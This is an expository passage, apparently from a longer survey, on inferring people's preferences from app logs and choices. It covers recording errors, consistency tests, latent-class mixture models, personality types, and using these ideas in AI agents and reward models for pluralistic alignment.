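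The team has since planned a larger test. A registry entry also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) describes experiments with 3,200 more white men. Some would have only one minute, because the researchers don't know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically. The entry, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

The same 2023 study audited Facebook and found a bias in Feed but none in the friend suggestions. Among 662 American users, Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts that the user had rated equally. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But Agan and colleagues asked users how much they wanted to see each post, whereas for each suggested friend they asked only how familiar the user was with that person. People can know someone well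 without wanting to be friends, so finding no bias in the suggestions is weak evidence that they match what users want.

For 104 of the users, the audit roughly shows how a post's chance of being seen combines with its chance of being chosen. Friends of the user's own race wrote 45 per cent of the ten posts the user rated highest, 51 per cent of the first ten in Feed, and 60 per cent of the ten posts the user had most recently reacted to or commented on. A system trained on those reactions would overstate the users' preference for their own group, partly because of what Feed had shown them.

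### Five warning signs on a news and video app

Some of the five conditions that Beshears and colleagues associate with a gap between people's choices and their actual interests fit Ines's app better than others. *Passive choice* describes the eight minutes of football clips that started by themselves on Thursday, but not the tap that came before them. *Complexity* is hardly a problem on a screen with three items. In retirement plans, participation is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds, and a feed of several hundred items might likewise lead users to adopt a rule such as tapping the top item.

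*Limited personal experience* matters because people learn what suits them from feedback. Video shop customers, for example, learned to return films on time by paying late fees. Ines finds out within a minute whether a clip is fun, but she gets no such feedback on whether skipping election reports for a year has made her a worse-informed voter. Her taps are therefore better evidence of what she enjoys than of what she needs to know.

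*Third-party marketing* helps explain why funds that track the same 500 American companies can charge fees that differ by a factor of ten. On the app, publishers write the headlines and pick the pictures, so a more appealing picture can get a clip more taps even if the clip itself is no better.

*Choices between present and future* may be the most serious of the five for a news app. Suppose, using numbers from Beshears and colleagues, that reading the election report takes Ines 4 units of effort and brings her 6 units of benefit the next day, and that she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. A day ahead, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so reading is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she plans to do it. At nine in the evening, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so reading is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she taps the football instead. Like the phone users who limited their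 own screen time, she has what Beshears and colleagues call two competing sets of revealed preferences. Ines's log contains only the evening set. The app could collect the other by letting her choose tomorrow's items today.

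## Misrecorded and misreported choices

Even if Ines has a real and lasting taste for football, an analyst could misjudge it because the log doesn't accurately reflect her choices. One of her recorded taps may have been accidental or made by someone else. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, since people also make mistakes when they describe their choices and preferences.

### Four kinds of error

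A log can record an event that was not a choice. A user's thumb may slip while they scroll, a clip may start by itself, or a bot may click a link. Filtering out suspicious accounts removes some bots, but not slips by real users.

A log can also attribute choices to the wrong person. Suppose Ines always picks football over the election report, and her partner, who uses the same account, always picks the report over football. The account's log will show inconsistent choices even though each of them has a consistent ranking.

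Logs often omit prices or the options a person had. *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) describes a British shopper who bought 2,901 different products over 207 days. The record includes a product's price only on the days the shopper bought it, so 98.4 per cent of the 600,507 combinations of product and day have no price. When the shopper didn't buy a product, the record also doesn't show whether the shopper rejected it or the shop had run out.

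Crawford and Polisson prove that an analyst can still run a revealed preference test by treating each missing price as an unknown and searching for values that would make the purchases consistent. But those values can be as high as necessary, so a contradiction can arise only among days on which the shopper bought exactly the same set of products. This shopper bought 60 per cent of the products only once, so a test on individual barcodes will reject very little unless the analyst can cap the missing prices, perhaps using other people's receipts.

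Finally, people misreport their choices or preferences, by mistake or on purpose. A household may forget to report half its shopping, or a man who mostly plays pop may say he listens to classical music.

### When one record in 20 is wrong

Even a low error rate can badly distort the record of an uncommon choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users choose to open an election report, and the log misrecords 5 per cent of those who open it and 5 per cent of those who don't. The log would then list 140 users as having opened the report, including 45 who had not.

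| | Log shows a choice | Log shows no choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the report | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Did not choose it | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The log shows 14 per cent of users choosing the report when only 10 per cent did. Of the 140 apparent choosers, 45 (about a third) never chose it. The log records more false choices than it misses real ones because nine times as many users didn't choose the report as did. If only 1 per cent of users had chosen it, the log would show 5.9 per cent at the same error rate, and 84 per cent of the apparent choosers would not have chosen the report.

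Repeated observations help if the errors are independent. Suppose everyone faces the same choice twice and chooses the same way both times. Of the people logged as choosing the report twice, about 98 per cent really did. But a badly placed button will make the same person mis-tap repeatedly, and then a second record adds little.

### Correcting for known error rates

An analyst who knows the error rates can work back to the true share. If α₀ is the chance that the log shows a choice where there was none, and α₁ is the chance that it misses a real one, then

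recorded share = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) × true share.

If 5% of choosers are recorded as non-choosers and 5% of non-choosers as choosers, a recorded share of 0.14 gives a true share of (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.10. This corrects the total, but in a sample of 1,000 people the analyst still can't tell which 45 of the 140 recorded choosers are false, and a system needs that information to personalise its recommendations.

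*Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) extended this reasoning to models of what influences a choice. It showed that misclassification shrinks every measured effect by the same factor, 1 − α₀ − α₁. If a new headline raises the true share of users who open the report from 10 to 30 per cent, the log will show a rise from 14 to 32 per cent. Dividing the 18-point rise by 0.9 gives the true rise of 20 points.

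Analysts rarely know the error rates, so Hausman and colleagues modified the standard logit and probit methods to estimate them along with the effects. Roughly, if people with almost no interest in politics still appear to open the report 5 per cent of the time, the model counts that 5 per cent as error. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve linking interest to choice.

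The correction also assumes that α₀ and α₁ are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1. If they added up to more than 1, every measured effect would have the wrong sign. The assumption of equal rates is doubtful for an app. Suppose phone and desktop users are equally likely to choose the report, at 10 per cent, but accidental taps create a false choice for 9 per cent of the phone users who didn't choose it and only 1 per cent of the desktop users who didn't. The logged rates are then 18.1 per cent for phones and 10.9 per cent for desktops, a false gap of 7.2 points. An analyst who applies the average false-choice rate of 5 per cent to everyone will divide by 0.95 and widen the gap to 7.6 points.

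Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, found the same problem in real data. They linked answers from two American surveys to official records of who received food stamps, so they could compare each correction with the truth. Where misreporting varied with people's characteristics, corrections that assumed the same rates for everyone made the bias worse in every case they examined. Corrections that let the rates vary did well with an accurate model of misreporting or a sample of verified answers. A developer could collect such a sample by asking randomly chosen users, right after a tap, whether they had meant to open the item.

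### Consistency tests on noisy records

A consistency test is even more sensitive to errors than a count. If each record has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a log of 50 choices has an 8 per cent chance of containing no errors. Many errors don't change the test's result, but a single one can make a consistent shopper's log violate GARP, the condition that the shopper's choices form no contradictory cycle.

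In 1985 Hal Varian proposed calculating how much the recorded quantities would have to change to be consistent. The inconsistent fruit shopper bought one apple and two pears on Monday, when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and two apples and one pear on Tuesday, when the prices were swapped. If we treat the quantities as weights, the smallest change that makes her choices consistent turns Monday's basket into about 0.9 apples and 1.8 pears, and Tuesday's into about 2.1 apples and 1.2 pears. The contradiction disappears because, at Monday's prices, Tuesday's adjusted basket costs slightly more than Monday's.

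The squares of these four changes add up to 0.1, the smallest total that would make the records consistent. If the shopper really is consistent, correcting the actual recording errors would also make the records consistent, so the squares of those errors must add up to at least 0.1. An analyst who knows the typical size of the errors can calculate how often their squares would add up to that much. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this happens less than 5 per cent of the time when their standard deviation is below about 0.1 of a fruit, so the analyst can reject consistency at that level only if the scales are that accurate.

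Varian's test requires the analyst to know the distribution of the errors, including its spread. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, need only a *centring condition*, an assumption about what the errors average out to. For household surveys the condition is

E[pₜ·wₜ] = 0 in every period t,

where pₜ is the list of prices, wₜ is the recorded quantities minus the true ones, and E is the average across households. Households may overstate their food and understate their clothing, as long as average total spending is right.

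The test then checks whether any pattern of errors could both satisfy this condition and make every household's true purchases consistent. Suppose every household is recorded as buying one unit of each good in the first period and two in the second, although prices have doubled after allowing for interest. No household that values the present at least as much as the future would plan that. Recording errors could explain the pattern in a single household, but to explain it in all of them, the errors would have to be biased in the same direction, which the centring condition forbids.

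Aguiar and Kashaev applied the test to data from the Spanish household survey that Crawford used to study smokers, to check whether households had fixed tastes and discounted each later quarter by the same factor. They also applied it to the experiment in which 154 people divided a budget among three goods 50 times, to check for ordinary utility maximisation.

| Data | Fail the error-free test | Errors allowed | Result with errors |
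|---|---|---|---|
| 185 single people | 84.3% | Quantities, with average spending right | Not rejected |
| 2,004 couples | 89.8% | Quantities, with average spending right | Rejected |
| 154 participants | 87.0% | Misread prices, right on average | Not rejected |
| The same 154 | 87.0% | Slips of the hand, zero on average | Rejected |

When the test allows for error, it therefore no longer rejects the model for single people or for participants who may have misread prices. An analyst who assumed no error would have found couples and single people almost equally irrational. The difference that appears once error is allowed for fits the shared-account problem, because two people who each plan consistently can make joint decisions that look inconsistent. When Aguiar and Kashaev treated each couple as two decision-makers, they could no longer reject the model.

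The sample of couples is 11 times larger, though, and a larger sample makes a false theory easier to reject. In simulations with 2,000 households that didn't fit the model, the test rejected it at least 72 per cent of the time. With a sample of 185, the number of single people, the test would probably reject a false model less often, so the result for single people supports the theory less strongly than it appears to.

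The results also depend on the centring condition. When Aguiar and Kashaev required errors in the quantity of each good to average zero, they strongly rejected the model of household planning. They prefer the condition on total spending because Danish researchers found that average spending in a household survey matched official records, but Aguiar and Kashaev have no such check for Spain. For the experiment, they used another team's data in which people tried to click on a target, and the misses averaged about zero.

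Errors in an app's log are less likely to average out. For example, autoplay can add viewing time that nobody chose, but it never removes any. An analyst would have to measure the added time before using a test of this kind.

### When an error allowance excuses anything

A consistency test has no power unless it restricts the errors, because, as Aguiar and Kashaev point out, some set of errors would always make the recorded purchases consistent. They criticise the common practice of calculating the smallest change that would make the purchases consistent and then leaving researchers to decide how large a change to accept. The fruit shopper passes or fails depending on whether the analyst thinks a tenth of a fruit is a plausible error, and an analyst who wants her to pass can always assume that the scales were less accurate.

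Their own test for misread prices may be too lenient. The test statistic was 17.9, and they would have rejected the theory only above 179.6. They show that some behaviour would still fail the test, but such a wide margin suggests that misread prices can explain away a great deal of inconsistent behaviour. Whether people misread prices that badly depends on eyesight and screen design, and needs separate evidence. The available check, in which 25 people tried to find a given point on a budget line, supports the assumption that errors average out but did not measure misread prices directly.

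### Comparing reports with records

In the Nielsen Homescan panel, American households scan their purchases at home. Einav, Leibtag and Nevo matched part of the 2004 data with a retailer's own records. According to Aguiar and Kashaev's summary, about 90 per cent of the quantities were exactly right, but only about half of the prices were.

Nielsen also appears to have caused some of the wrong prices. Where it had a store's price data, it seems to have filled in the price itself and ignored discounts the customer received. This can make a sensible shopper look irrational. If pears were on sale for 0.9 on Monday instead of the recorded 2, the fruit shopper spent 2.8 that day, and Tuesday's basket would have cost her 2.9 that day. She couldn't have bought that basket with what she spent, so her choices are consistent.

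Survey answers about sensitive matters can be much less accurate. Meyer and Mittag report that in some surveys more than half of the people who receive a welfare benefit fail to say so. Some may forget or misunderstand the question, and others may be embarrassed. How to correct for these errors depends on the reason, since forgetting might be fairly random while embarrassment probably varies with a person's circumstances.

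Accuracy in these comparisons depended on the question and who answered it, so they don't support a general rule that records are better than reports.

### Showing an AI system what you want, or telling it

People who use AI agents face the same choice in practice, since they can let the agent learn from their past decisions or write it instructions. Ellis and Huang compared the two approaches in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026). They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while they wrote. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Any of the choices, including the agents', could determine a participant's bonus, so participants had a reason to take the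 task seriously.

Ellis and Huang gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each participant and counted how many of the new choices it predicted.

| Information about the participant | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions the model wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

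Without information about the person, the model's predictions were 65 per cent accurate. Written instructions raised accuracy by six percentage points, and past choices raised it by nine. The three-point difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra correct prediction for every two or three people. A conventional economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75 per cent.

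Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Nearly everybody answers the easy questions the same way, so two choices from those were not enough.

The instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people found them hard to write. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while the model's versions averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the participants' own. Results also varied between participants, with choices working better for 46 per cent, instructions for 28 per cent, and the rest tied.

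Participants chose between an agent that followed their instructions and one that followed their history. Among those for whom the choice affected accuracy, 56 per cent picked the more accurate agent, a share that Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from chance. Letting users make this choice would therefore not reliably give them the more accurate agent.

### Why better prediction doesn't settle what people value

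Ellis and Huang score both agents against what people chose later, in the same kind of task. If someone has a bias that affects all 26 choices, an agent that copies it gets a higher score, and an instruction to avoid the bias would count as a mistake.

This matters most for the people whose choices had the largest advantage over their instructions. Some questions tested for a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. A person might prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides the chances in the first by four, which under standard theory should not change anyone's preference. Choices and instructions worked about equally well for participants who never showed such patterns, but choices did better by about seven points for those who showed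 all four that the questions could detect.

Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. That may be true, but some of them might call the pattern a mistake if someone pointed it out, and would want an agent to avoid it. The experiment can't distinguish complicated preferences from mistakes because participants weren't asked which choices they stood by. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences differ, for instance because people favour the present or want to look good, it may be unclear which are the true ones.

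Lotteries are also unusually simple choices. Participants saw both options with their exact odds, and only money was at stake, so nobody had to weigh fun against being informed. If Ines asked her app to put election news first in the week before a vote and then tapped football anyway, this scoring method would count her request as a bad prediction, although it may be the best evidence she has given of what she values.

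## How latent-profile models sort people into groups

Ines's log covers only four evenings, so an analyst would have to pool it with other people's. A latent-profile model does this by assuming that the population consists of a few hidden groups and that everyone in a group behaves according to the same probabilities. The analyst estimates what the groups are like, then works out which group each person probably belongs to.

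### The mixture likelihood

Suppose an app has two kinds of users. Browsers make up 60 per cent of them and open each news item with probability 0.2. Readers make up the other 40 per cent and open each item with probability 0.7. The app has shown one user, Omar, five news items, and he has opened three.

A browser would open exactly three with probability 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.051, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three items out of five. A reader would do so with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. Multiplying each probability by the size of its group gives 0.031 for browsers and 0.123 for readers. Omar is therefore a reader with probability 0.123 / (0.031 + 0.123) = 0.80.

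The sum in that denominator, 0.154, is the probability that a randomly chosen user opens three items out of five. In general, person i's contribution to the likelihood is

ℓᵢ = Σₖ πₖ f(yᵢ; θₖ),

where yᵢ is the person's record, πₖ is the share of the population in group k, and f(yᵢ; θₖ) is the probability of that record for someone with the group's parameters θₖ. This is a *mixture model*. The analyst multiplies the contributions of all users together and looks for the shares and parameters that make the product as large as possible.

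Three kinds of model differ in their choice of f. Latent profile analysis, in the narrow sense, uses continuous indicators, such as minutes watched, and f is usually a normal distribution. Latent class analysis uses categorical indicators, so the browser and reader model is strictly a latent class model. In a *latent-class choice model*, f is a choice rule such as the logit formula, and each group has its own utility function.

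In *Generalized Random Utility Models with Multiple Types*, Azari Soufiani, Diao and colleagues built a model of this third kind for people who rank products, using sushi as the example. A product's utility has one part that is the same for everybody and another that depends on how its features, such as heaviness, combine with the person's characteristics, such as age. Each hidden type has its own weights for these combinations.

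A choice model can predict what a group would pick from a new menu, which an opening rate alone can't. It also reduces a single logit formula's problem with near-duplicates. If two thirds of users nearly always choose football and the rest nearly always choose news, the model predicts that a second football clip will mostly take clicks from the first. But the model needs a record of each menu, which many logs lack.

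### The expectation-maximisation algorithm

In practice the analyst knows neither the groups' sizes nor their habits. If she knew which users were readers, she could count how often they open news, and if she knew how often each group opens news, she could work out which users are probably readers. The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm alternates between these two calculations. The example below applies it to 1,000 users who each saw five news items.

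1. The analyst starts with a guess, say that half the users are readers, that readers open news with probability 0.6 and that browsers do so with probability 0.3.
2. In the expectation step, she uses the guess to calculate each user's probability of being a reader. Someone who opened three items gets 72 per cent.
3. In the maximisation step, she re-estimates the groups and counts that user as 0.72 of a reader and 0.28 of a browser. Across all users this adds up to 442 readers, who opened 63 per cent of their items, and 558 browsers, who opened 22 per cent.
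4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new figures until they stop changing.

| Items opened | Users | Probability of being a reader, first guess | Probability of being a reader, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 257 | 18% | 4% |
| 2 | 176 | 43% | 30% |
| 3 | 154 | 72% | 80% |
| 4 | 148 | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 67 | 97% | 99.7% |

The true groups would produce these counts on average, so the estimates end up close to 40 per cent readers and opening rates of 0.7 and 0.2.

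Each round either raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones and not the best overall. If the first guess gives both groups the same opening rate, every user gets the same probability of being a reader and the groups never separate. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from many starting points.

### When the app ranks news higher for some users

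The 80 per cent figure assumes that the app showed Omar news in the same way as everyone else. Suppose it put news at the top of his screen. Browsers often tap whatever comes first, so they open news in that position with probability 0.5. Readers look for news wherever it is, so their probability rises only to 0.8. A browser would now open three out of five with probability 0.313 and a reader with probability 0.205. After allowing for group sizes, the analyst would put the chance that Omar is a reader at 30 per cent. If the log doesn't record position, she will still calculate 80 per cent. As with Ines's football clips, the app may have caused the error by moving news up Omar's screen after a few early taps.

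The groups could also be an effect of the layout. All 1,000 users might have the same tastes and open news with probability 0.7 when it is at the top and 0.2 when it is further down. If the app puts news at the top for 40 per cent of them, the counts will be the same as in the table, and the EM algorithm will find the same two groups. The "readers" would then be the users who saw news at the top. An analyst who has a record of position can include it in f, but she can separate its effect from that of taste only if position varied among otherwise similar users or for the same user.

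The calculation for Omar also multiplies the probabilities of his five decisions, which assumes they are independent once we know his group. Habit violates this assumption. If people merely repeated a random first choice, the model would sort them into one group that appears to love news and another that appears to avoid it.

### How many groups?

Adding a group never makes the best fit worse, so the analyst needs a reason to stop. The usual one is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC),

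BIC = −2 log L + p log n,

where L is the maximised likelihood, p is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of people. Lower is better. For the 1,000 users in the table, BIC is about 3,912 with one group, 3,476 with two and 3,490 with three. The third group adds two parameters, which cost 14 points, and barely improves the fit.

Another way to choose the number of groups is the *bootstrap likelihood ratio test*. To compare two groups with three, the analyst fits both models and measures how much the third group improves the log-likelihood. She then simulates several hundred datasets from the fitted two-group model, fits both models to each, and counts how often the third group brings as large an improvement by chance. If it rarely does, she accepts the third group. She needs the simulation because no test statistic for the number of groups has a known distribution, as Bruhin,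 Fehr and Schunk (2018) point out in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*.

Bruhin and colleagues also avoid BIC, which has performed poorly in simulations at choosing the number of groups. They use a criterion that favours models that assign people to groups with little uncertainty. It divides the uncertainty in people's group memberships by the improvement in log-likelihood over a single-group model. Because it is undefined for one group, it can help to choose between three groups and four but can't show whether there is more than one.

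A confident assignment is also weaker evidence of a good fit than it looks. Suppose someone opens 40 news items out of 100. The browser and reader model classes her as a browser with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, although she opens twice as much news as the model predicts for a browser. The probability measures how well a group fits her relative to the other groups in the model, so it can be close to 1 even when none of them fits. With long enough records, nearly everybody gets a confident assignment.

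### Groups that don't exist

Viewing times usually have a skewed distribution, with many short visits and a few very long ones. A single normal curve fits such data badly because it is symmetric. Two normal curves fit much better, with a narrow one for the short visits and a wide one for the tail. With enough data, BIC will therefore favour two groups even if every viewer comes from the same population. In 2003 the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran demonstrated this for models of how people change over time. They simulated a single population with a skewed distribution, and the standard criteria favoured more than one group. Such a result is evidence against a single normal curve, but a single population can have some other shape.

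The same thing can happen with simple taps. Suppose 1,200 users differ in how much they like news, and their opening probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no clusters anywhere. If each of them sees five items, about 200 users will open none, 200 will open one, and so on up to five. BIC is lowest for three groups:

- 28 per cent of users, who open 11 per cent of the news they see
- 44 per cent, who open half of it
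- 28 per cent, who open 89 per cent of it.

A developer might call the three groups avoiders, samplers and enthusiasts. They predict exactly the same counts as the even spread, so no statistical test on these data could show that nobody belongs to any of them. With longer records, three groups could no longer match the even spread, and the best number of groups would keep rising as the data grew, which is a sign that people differ by degree.

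### When the data identify the groups

A mixture is identified if only one set of groups and shares could have produced the data. *Identifying Heterogeneity in Economic Choice and Selection Models Using Mixtures* (Fox and Gandhi, 2008) gives an exact condition for identification when the analyst observes each person once and knows their options. Each group has a response function, which describes what its members would choose in every situation. The mixture is identified if and only if these functions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the condition fails, there are two mixtures with no group in common that fit the data equally well.

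Suppose two screens each offer football and news. If half of all users choose football on both screens and the other half choose news on both, the choices on each screen will split evenly. They will also split evenly if half choose football on the first screen and news on the second, while the rest do the opposite. Data that record each person on only one screen can't be used to distinguish these two populations, but a log that links each user's two choices can.

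These models therefore rely heavily on repeated observations of each person. With one news item per person, the analyst knows only that 40 per cent of users opened it, which fits a mix of browsers and readers but also a single group with an opening rate of 0.4. Five items per person can identify at most three groups of this kind, because the counts of items opened supply five independent frequencies and four groups would have seven parameters.

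Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that their choice model is identified if the errors have a suitable distribution, such as the normal, and if the people and products vary enough. Even then, it is identified only up to the order of the types, because swapping the numbers of group 1 and group 2 leaves the likelihood unchanged. The analyst also has to name the groups. If the algorithm finds a group with an opening rate of 0.7, the analyst might call its members "readers", when "people who saw news first" might be more accurate.

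### Four personality types

Psychologists mostly describe personality with about five continuous traits, such as neuroticism, and have long doubted that people fall into distinct types. In *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (2018), Gerlach, Farb and colleagues looked for types in four questionnaire datasets, which ranged from about 145,000 to 575,000 respondents and totalled more than 1.5 million.

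Gerlach and colleagues placed each respondent as a point in a space with one dimension for each of five traits. Plots of one or two dimensions at a time showed no obvious clusters apart from a peak in the middle. The researchers then fitted a mixture of normal distributions, and 13 components gave the best BIC. Early runs had produced up to 20, which Gerlach told Live Science were statistical artefacts (*Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*). To remove spurious components, the researchers compared the number of people around each one with the number in randomised data in which the five traits were independent. Four components passed this test. Northwestern University announced them as average, reserved, self-centred and role model in *Personality types are real after all* (2018), and suggested that they might interest hiring managers.

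Freudenstein and colleagues replied in 2019 that the four types might be neither robust nor exhaustive. They agreed that the analysis had found four meaningful types, but said that only 42 per cent of respondents fitted exactly one of them and that the other datasets produced more than four. Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral accept the 42 per cent figure in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019). They attribute the extra types to shorter questionnaires, which measure traits less precisely, and say they had claimed only "at least four" types, the ones that appeared in every dataset. They add that they never meant to assign everyone to a type, and they agree that practitioners should not use such typologies.

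They defend the claim that some regions of the space hold up to 75 per cent more people than one would expect. They suggest assigning people to a type only if they are close to its centre. At the widest distance they recommend, only 5 per cent of respondents belong to any type, and almost all of these belong to exactly one. The other 95 per cent have no type, so a service that assigned every user to the nearest one would mislabel nearly everybody.

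Gerlach and colleagues point out that trait scores are imprecise too. With a typical questionnaire, someone with an average score on a trait differs significantly from only 40 per cent of other respondents. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences between people, and also about types, because the analysis builds them from the same scores.

Skew is a further problem, because the procedure can report several meaningful clusters even when the data have a single peak, as Katahira and colleagues (2020) found with simulated data in a commentary on the original study. Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019) concede that this can happen, but argue that skew can't fully explain the dense regions in their data. Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On "New" Personality Types*, see no compelling reason to give up continuous traits. The figures in the reply by Gerlach and colleagues support that view,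 at least for practical purposes, because continuous traits describe everybody and can't be replaced by a description that covers one person in 20.

### Three kinds of generosity

Bruhin and colleagues had more success with types of social preference. They asked Swiss university students to make 117 choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. In their model, a person's utility is

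U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff,

where the weight w depends on whether the person is ahead of the partner or behind, and on whether the partner has just been kind or unkind. Someone with a weight of w will pay up to w / (1 − w) to give the partner one more dollar, so a weight of 0.46 corresponds to about 86 cents. The students repeated the choices three months later, and 160 of them provided usable data for both sessions.

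| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | pays 86 cents to give the partner $1 | pays 19 cents to give the partner $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to give the partner $1 | pays 7 cents to give the partner $1 |
| Behindness averse | about 10% | no significant willingness to give | pays 78 cents to take $1 from the partner |

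The three-type model assigned people to types most clearly in both sessions, and its estimates were mostly stable over the three months. With two or four types, the estimates changed significantly. The three-type model put 76 per cent of people in the same type both times, compared with about 42 per cent expected if people had moved between types at random, given the sizes of the groups. The smallest type was the least reliable, since only 56.5 per cent of its members in the second session had belonged to it in the first.

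Bruhin and colleagues also used the types to predict behaviour in different games, which is a harder test than predicting the same choices again. In the trust games, a partner could take a risk that benefited the student, who then decided whether to repay the trust at a personal cost. Age, gender, personality and similar measures explained 5.9 per cent of the variation in repayment. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9 per cent, and adding separate estimates for each of the 160 students raised it only to 37.4 per cent. The three types have 12 preference parameters in total, compared with 640 for the individual estimates.

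This is good evidence that the types are a useful summary. It doesn't show that the students fall into three distinct groups, because individual estimates vary considerably within each type, and Bruhin and colleagues can't say how much of that variation is noise. The model also wrongly predicted that behindness-averse students would repay trust only by mistake, when in fact they repaid it about as often as the moderate altruists did.

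Several earlier studies defined their types in advance and classified around half of their participants as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues, who found no selfish type, think that many of those people were moderate altruists, and that the experiments failed to detect their willingness to give when it cost them little. The three types that Bruhin and colleagues found may not exist in other populations. They mention a study of 3,500 people in Germany in which roughly two thirds disliked inequality both when they were ahead and when they were behind, which doesn't match any of the three types.

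### Value profiles in ordinary language

Language models can describe people in sentences instead of parameters. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's past ratings, such as whether chatbot replies were toxic, and asked it to write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much the description improved these predictions compared with knowing nothing about the person.

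On the four largest of the six datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the predictive information in the ratings that the model used to write them. Demographics added little, except in an American opinion survey whose demographic details included political affiliation.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups. They started with 100 candidate profiles, chose a small set that together best predicted everyone's ratings, and assigned each person to the profile that best fitted that person's ratings. This resembles a mixture model, except that each person belongs entirely to one group. Two groups kept 60 per cent of the information in the toxicity ratings and 51 per cent in the opinion survey. On both, eight groups did about as well as giving everyone their own profile. The groups kept much less of the information in hate-speech ratings and a collection of moral judgements.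 The researchers suggest that opinions on those tasks may not fall into a few groups, but they can't rule out that their method missed the right ones.

With these profiles, a language model also writes the label that an analyst would otherwise have to invent. The description is easier to read and correct than a list of parameters. But a fluent sentence such as "she puts free speech above avoiding offence" can seem better supported than "group 2" when both rest on the same ratings. Someone who skims and rarely marks anything as toxic might get the same description. Sorensen and colleagues show that the second model's predictions change sensibly when the profile changes, which is evidence that the model uses the profile's meaning but doesn't show whether the person would endorse the description.

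### Mixtures of reward models

Developers of chatbots often train a *reward model*, which scores possible answers, on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people always prefer short answers and 40 per cent always prefer long ones. A single reward model will score short answers slightly higher, and a system that maximises the score will give everyone short answers. A mixture has a separate reward function rₖ for each group, and the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer a to answer b is

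P(a over b) = Σₖ πₖ / (1 + exp(rₖ(b) − rₖ(a))).

The system can then give each group the answers its members prefer. This only works if each person makes several comparisons. With one comparison per person, the same 60 per cent could come from a single group of people who are all nearly indifferent.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to values in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method asks people which of two courses of action better serves each of several named values, and which of the two they prefer overall. It uses the first kind of answer to learn how to score actions on each value, with the same scoring for everyone, and the second to sort people into groups, each with its own weights on the values. This assumes that people largely agree about what the values mean and differ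 only in how much they care about each. They have so far tested the method only in simulated environments.

To choose the number of groups, they divide the average disagreement between people and their own group by the disagreement between the two most similar groups. A lower ratio is better. Suppose that with three groups, people disagree with their own group on 8 per cent of comparisons on average, and the two most similar groups disagree with each other on 10 per cent. The ratio is 0.8. If merging those two groups raises the first figure to 12 per cent and the second to 30 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.4, so two groups are better by this criterion. The criterion discourages near-duplicate groups but, like Bruhin and colleagues' measure, needs at least two groups.

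Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review methods for representing people who disagree and warn that a component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. The avoiders, samplers and enthusiasts are an extreme case, since these groups don't exist even though they predict the counts perfectly. Wu and Bodhwani want developers to check whether the components survive resampling, carry over to new questions and predict better than a few earlier answers would, and to ask people whether the labels fit. They add that a mixture can't recover an opinion that people couldn't express through the available answers.

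The number of components can also affect how much influence people have. Suppose a developer has three components and gives each equal weight in the system's answers. If a new analysis splits one of them into two similar halves, that viewpoint's share rises from a third to a half, even though nobody's views have changed. Weighting each component by the number of people in it avoids this, provided the components correspond to real groups and the sample represents the population.

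## Grouping people whose choices one utility function can explain

A mixture model needs a formula for how each group behaves, such as a fixed opening rate or the logit rule, and the groups it finds depend on that formula. Economists can also form groups without such a formula, by putting people together if a single utility function could explain all their choices. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, look for the smallest number of such groups.

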